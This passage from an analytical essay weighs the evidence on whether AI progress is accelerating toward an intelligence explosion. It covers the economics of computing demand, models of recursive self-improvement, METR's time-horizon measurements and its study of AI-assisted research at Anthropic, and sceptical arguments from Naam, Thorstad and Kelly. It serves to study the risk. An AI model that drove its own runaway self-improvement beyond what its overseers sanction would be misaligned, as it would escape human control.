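Critics have questioned Bloom and colleagues' use of percentage growth to measure research productivity, since a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971. If each researcher had kept adding the same number of transistors every year, productivity by this measure would still have fallen. That is a fair objection to the word "productivity", but Kurzweil also forecasts percentage growth, so the decline still counts against his mechanism. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the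 Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the decline comes from the researchers. When a profession expands that much, later recruits may be less suited to it, so this part of the decline needn't mean that ideas have become harder to find.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) disagree more directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, high-quality patents per researcher showed little sign of long-term decline, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can split one invention into several applications. But if they are right, a shortage of ideas wasn't the problem, and a machine that produced ideas in abundance might do less for the economy than Bloom and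 colleagues' identity suggests.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, overall growth may change little. In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) took only the part of Kurzweil's book about Moore's law seriously. In his view, its consequences depend on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity people buy, so their total spending stays the same.

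Suppose an economy spends 5% of its income on computing, and the price then halves ten times while total income stays the same.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Share of income spent on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | 5% |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 20% |

The share matters because, as Kling explains, computers' contribution to overall productivity growth is their own productivity growth multiplied by their share of the economy. If computing productivity grows by 50% a year, it adds 2.5 percentage points to overall growth when the share is 5%, about 0.6 if the share falls to 1.25%, and 10 if it rises to 20%. The same hardware trend can therefore lead to stagnation or explosive growth. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

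Quiggin gives communications as an example of the explosive case. Productivity growth there had been 4% or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to about 70% a year around 1990 for anything people could send in digital form. Even a few years of such growth across a large part of the economy would upset most economic forecasts. In the other case, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and the rest of the economy changes little.

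He also suggested why the elasticity might stay near 1. In problems like weather forecasting, steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power, so buyers keep needing more of it but don't get dramatically better results. (He called such problems polynomial, but his readers pointed out that he meant exponential.) The language models that Mertens and colleagues studied behave similarly.

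In 2005 Quiggin thought the price elasticity of demand for computing was slightly above 1. Between early 2023 and late 2025, spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold while the price of a given amount of computing fell to about a third. If the fall in price explained the whole increase, the elasticity would be about 3.5, but companies bought the chips mainly because AI had become more capable and they expected customers to pay for it later.

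At the end of November, Quiggin (2026) applied his old argument to this gamble in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, he expects society to benefit but investors to lose most of what they spent on data centres. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible because spending on the use of AI models seemed to be levelling off, but added that nobody could be sure.

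### The productivity figures so far

There is little evidence from before modern AI that cheap computing speeds up everything else. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, when few firms had a computer, and by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, when almost all of them did. Growth might have been even lower without computers, and the statistics largely miss free services such as online maps. But if making calculation many millions of times cheaper had greatly sped up progress in general, the effect should be easier to see.

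AI raises productivity in particular jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among beginners. The effect on the whole economy again depends on the share of work that AI does. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. AI can now do many tasks that it couldn't do then, so his 4.6% now looks too low, but a very large gain still requires AI to do a large share of the work.

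The most recent estimate is in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026 by Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He calculated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms because American companies import most of the equipment. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up brings the total to about 0.6%.

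GDP rises when a company builds a data centre, even if nobody ever does anything useful with it, and when an investor who feels richer buys a car, but neither is in itself a gain in productivity. Furman called the signs of actual productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". New technology has been slow to raise measured productivity before. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s but got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric power.

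## Feedback: whether AI that improves AI makes progress speed up

Figures for the whole economy are a poor guide to AI research, because AI can do some of that research itself. If better AI helps people build the next AI sooner, and that one helps them even more, progress could keep speeding up. This idea, called recursive self-improvement, is the current form of the argument for acceleration. It doesn't depend on Kurzweil's cosmic history, because the feedback happens inside a few companies and people can try to measure it.

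*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes two views of the loop. Some observers think it is the start of Good's intelligence explosion. Others compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which also helped engineers write better software but caused no explosion. Both groups can accept that some feedback exists and still disagree about its strength.

### The self-improvement equation

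The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed it would be no higher than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

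With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. But suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently the software uses computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k, and

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 87% as long if λ − β is 0.2 and 123% if it is −0.3. The table applies this to a process whose first doubling takes a year.

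| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

If the accelerating case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation would stop holding at some point, though perhaps only after A had grown enormously. The middle column is Kurzweil's simplest model, in which λ and β are both 1.

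Li and colleagues use the central estimates from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's reason for capping λ at 1. One estimate that the working paper cites gives a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio λ/β. A ratio below 1 means that growth slows down, so this range allows for growth that either slows down or speeds up.

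The equation also leaves out data, holds the supply of computers fixed, and assumes that AI needs no human help. As long as people do an essential part of the work, research effort will grow more slowly than A.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

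METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

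A shrinking doubling time would match the accelerating column of the table, but these figures are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR couldn't tell how much longer a task it could manage. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The harder tasks that METR used in November were meant for models like this, but they also make the newest results less comparable with the oldest.

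Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon is rather like the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it will last 100 hours on average. Reducing the chance to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000 hours, and reducing it to zero makes the average infinite. Yet that AI would be perfectly reliable at only one kind of task, and it might still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas. The time horizon can therefore accelerate dramatically while the abilities that matter for research improve at a modest pace. The measure also doesn't identify what caused the improvement.

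### Inside Anthropic

METR looked for the cause more directly by studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing people there for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

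METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but didn't think any of them could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast.

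Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look better.

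I think the report is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, weaker evidence about why, and still weaker evidence of an explosion. An explosion requires a pace that keeps rising, but a new tool can double the speed of research once and then have no further effect. In the accelerating column of the table, the growth rate doubles only after A has grown 32-fold (32^0.2 = 2). To conclude anything about λ − β from a doubling of the pace, we need to know how much A rose in the meantime, and there is no agreed way to measure A.

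Google DeepMind has given seemingly conflicting accounts. According to Decrypt, it reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

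Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab has to put in more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, while the curve stayed as straight as before. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, even an internal one.

### A loop that may be too weak

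The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that even if AI did all the research, the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength means the ratio λ/β, his estimate implies a value between 0.1 and 0.2. With β at about 1, each doubling would then take about 1.8 times as long as the last.

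Naam still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly by the standards of other technologies, because companies can keep increasing their spending on computers and researchers. He claims that the feedback loop couldn't keep up the pace without those increases. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his answer.

Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, also summarises the other sceptics there. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but still possible, because in the model it only requires AI's ability to find ideas to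 improve faster than ideas become harder to find.

In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether companies could make up for a weak loop by running enormous numbers of AI agents. He argues from experiments that extra agents speed up work on many problems but add little on the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If so, λ is small for the problems that could lead to breakthroughs. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like.

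The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the opposite. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields people can check answers automatically and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In mathematics, AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Patel adds that AI works about ten times as fast as people and never stops. Most people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so one automated researcher would do about 42 times as much as a human one (Patel rounds this to 50).

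His comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A proof checker can confirm a theorem in hours or less and at little cost, whereas researchers usually have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works on one. But they can test many ideas on small models first, so the difference is a matter of degree.

### Why the measurements disagree

Naam wrote in a September essay that there was no sign of acceleration, while METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. They differed partly because METR had seen models that the public had not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Including the internal models made that reading harder to believe and raised the estimated speed-up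 from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

This kind of gap will recur if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. Outsiders' graphs will then lag behind actual progress by the length of the delay. But outsiders can test public models in ways that a company might not choose, so neither set of data is better in every way.

A larger source of confusion is that some figures describe what goes into research and others what comes out.

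| Measure | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working time at OpenAI, August 2026 | Input | 3.1 agent days per human working day |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Input | 8 times as much |
| Productivity as Anthropic's staff judged it, October 2026 | Opinion | About 12 times as high |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Output | Rising 1.9 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Output | Rising at a steady rate |

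Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on Slack, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier company survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

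It is also unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of a similar claim from April. On that reading, the company would be equally happy to give up its AI if every technical employee instead did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

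The twelvefold and 1.9-fold figures are compatible. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and half on waiting for experiments that take as long as ever. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% of the original time, making it 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. I chose the equal split for illustration, but something like it would explain why engineers can feel that AI has transformed their work while the benchmarks improve much less.

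Some sceptics think even faster growth in spending on compute is driving Anthropic's gains, reports Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR's finding answers part of this objection, since it excludes faster growth in the computing used for training, but it leaves unclear how much the company increased the computing it uses for experiments and for running its AI assistants. If the extra help from AI depends on buying many more chips, the feedback loop can go no faster than chip supply and financing allow.

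### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that the idea of such an explosion depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't justified. Growth would have to keep accelerating over a very long range, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence.

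He then gives reasons to expect growth to slow down: good ideas become harder to find, a process with many parts goes no faster than its slowest part allows, hardware has physical limits, and in fields such as chess, exponentially more computing has produced only steady gains in performance. He thinks the best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers's argument, for example, requires that more intelligent systems be proportionately better at designing their successors, which is close to assuming that λ is at least as large as β.

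Thorstad is right that this assumption needs evidence, which neither Good nor Chalmers supplies. But most of his reasons for expecting a slowdown are also inadequate. They show that β is above zero or that growth must eventually end, but both can be true even if λ exceeds β for long enough to produce an explosion.

The chess example depends on how one measures performance. Under the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one. Suppose a program gains 400 points every four years. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every four years. Ord uses this case to show that the same progress can look steady on one natural scale and explosive on another. A true singularity would appear on both scales, because a number can't grow beyond every limit unless its logarithm does too. So steady gains in Elo are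 compatible with a self-sustaining loop.

The appeal to extraordinary claims is harder to weigh. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sympathises with it, since enormous changes rarely arrive on schedule. But he notes that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The forecast concerned one ability rather than whether growth would keep accelerating, so its failure doesn't refute Thorstad. It suggests, though, that people who begin with strong doubts about AI should revise their views faster in response to evidence than those forecasters did. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change but not on its direction.

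### Can a mind build a better one?

Kevin Kelly had doubted the loop for a different reason. In The Technium, he points out that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than itself. He distinguishes between minds that can imagine another intelligence but not build one, minds that can build an equal, and minds that can build a superior that can then build its own superior. Kelly says nobody has shown that humans belong to the last kind, though people assume they do.

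The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out how people build things. No single person could make an airliner from scratch, but thousands of people with tools, records and a division of labour can. The builders of a mind also don't have to understand everything that goes into it. Human intelligence came from natural selection, which involves no understanding, and engineers now train networks whose workings they can't fully explain. Kelly allows that greater intelligence might have to evolve slowly, but training is also a kind of trial and error, and it takes months instead of millions of years.

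He is still right that making something better than oneself at one task doesn't guarantee that it can make something better in turn. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary of the report, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. If this remains true, people will limit how fast the feedback loop runs, however good their AI assistants become.

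### Experiments take time

In another essay, *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly argued that believers in a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. He said nobody can find out how cells age just by thinking about it. Researchers have to run experiments on living things, which take time, and a superhuman intelligence would still have to wait for the results.

This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for self-improving software, because most experiments in AI research are computations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the same progress that creates better AI can also shorten the time experiments take. An improvement that halves the computation needed for training lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same computers, or finish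 each one sooner.

Ord defines the generation time of a loop in which AI improves AI as the time one cycle takes. It can be seconds for an AI that rewrites the instructions around it, months for a new way of training a model, and decades for a successor to the machines that print chips. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow ones continue too.

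A thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, shows why generation time is so important. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new chip in less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, but every later one takes three months. The singularity disappears, and computers get 16 times faster every year instead.

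Ord proves in general that if there is any minimum generation time, A stays finite at every date, however much each generation adds. This rules out a literal singularity, but progress can still be fast. In one of his examples, each generation adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If every generation took six months, the gain would be more than three-millionfold in two and a half years. Li and colleagues similarly assume a fixed three-month delay before a new model can help with research. Using the working paper's estimates, they find that A never becomes infinite, but the total number of times it has doubled eventually doubles about every six months.

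Kurzweil's double exponential is growth of this kind. Kelly's argument therefore counts against an instant singularity but does not rule out the sort Kurzweil had in mind.

Data could be a slower part of the loop than computing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that companies can generate unlimited practice in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Similarly, AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. Many other skills depend on experience of the world, which can only be gathered in real time. Optimists reply that automated researchers would start by inventing a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Nobody knows how hard that would be. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks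 several times during the study and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Li and colleagues worked out how much data an ideal observer would need to distinguish accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and exactly how strong any feedback would be, and has to determine only whether the improvements are arriving faster and faster. The table shows how long this takes with a 5% risk of error either way, if λ − β is 0.39 and A initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

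| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to collect them | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer learns whether it is speeding up while most of the expected time remains, but with a few big steps, the observer learns this almost too late to use it. Weaker feedback is harder to detect, and with λ − β at 0.2, the observer would need over 1.5 times as many improvements.

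Real observers are much worse off than the ideal observer because they don't know the initial rate and see model releases and benchmark scores instead of individual ideas. Published results can also change afterwards. Li and colleagues mention that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The months they give illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Even a company with complete internal records would fall well short of the ideal observer.

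Ord adds that no finite stretch of data can prove that growth is heading for a singularity. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but A would still be finite at every date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that a singularity was coming. What happens later depends on returns at levels of A that nobody has reached. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, because a singularity can't happen unless those times fall rapidly towards zero.
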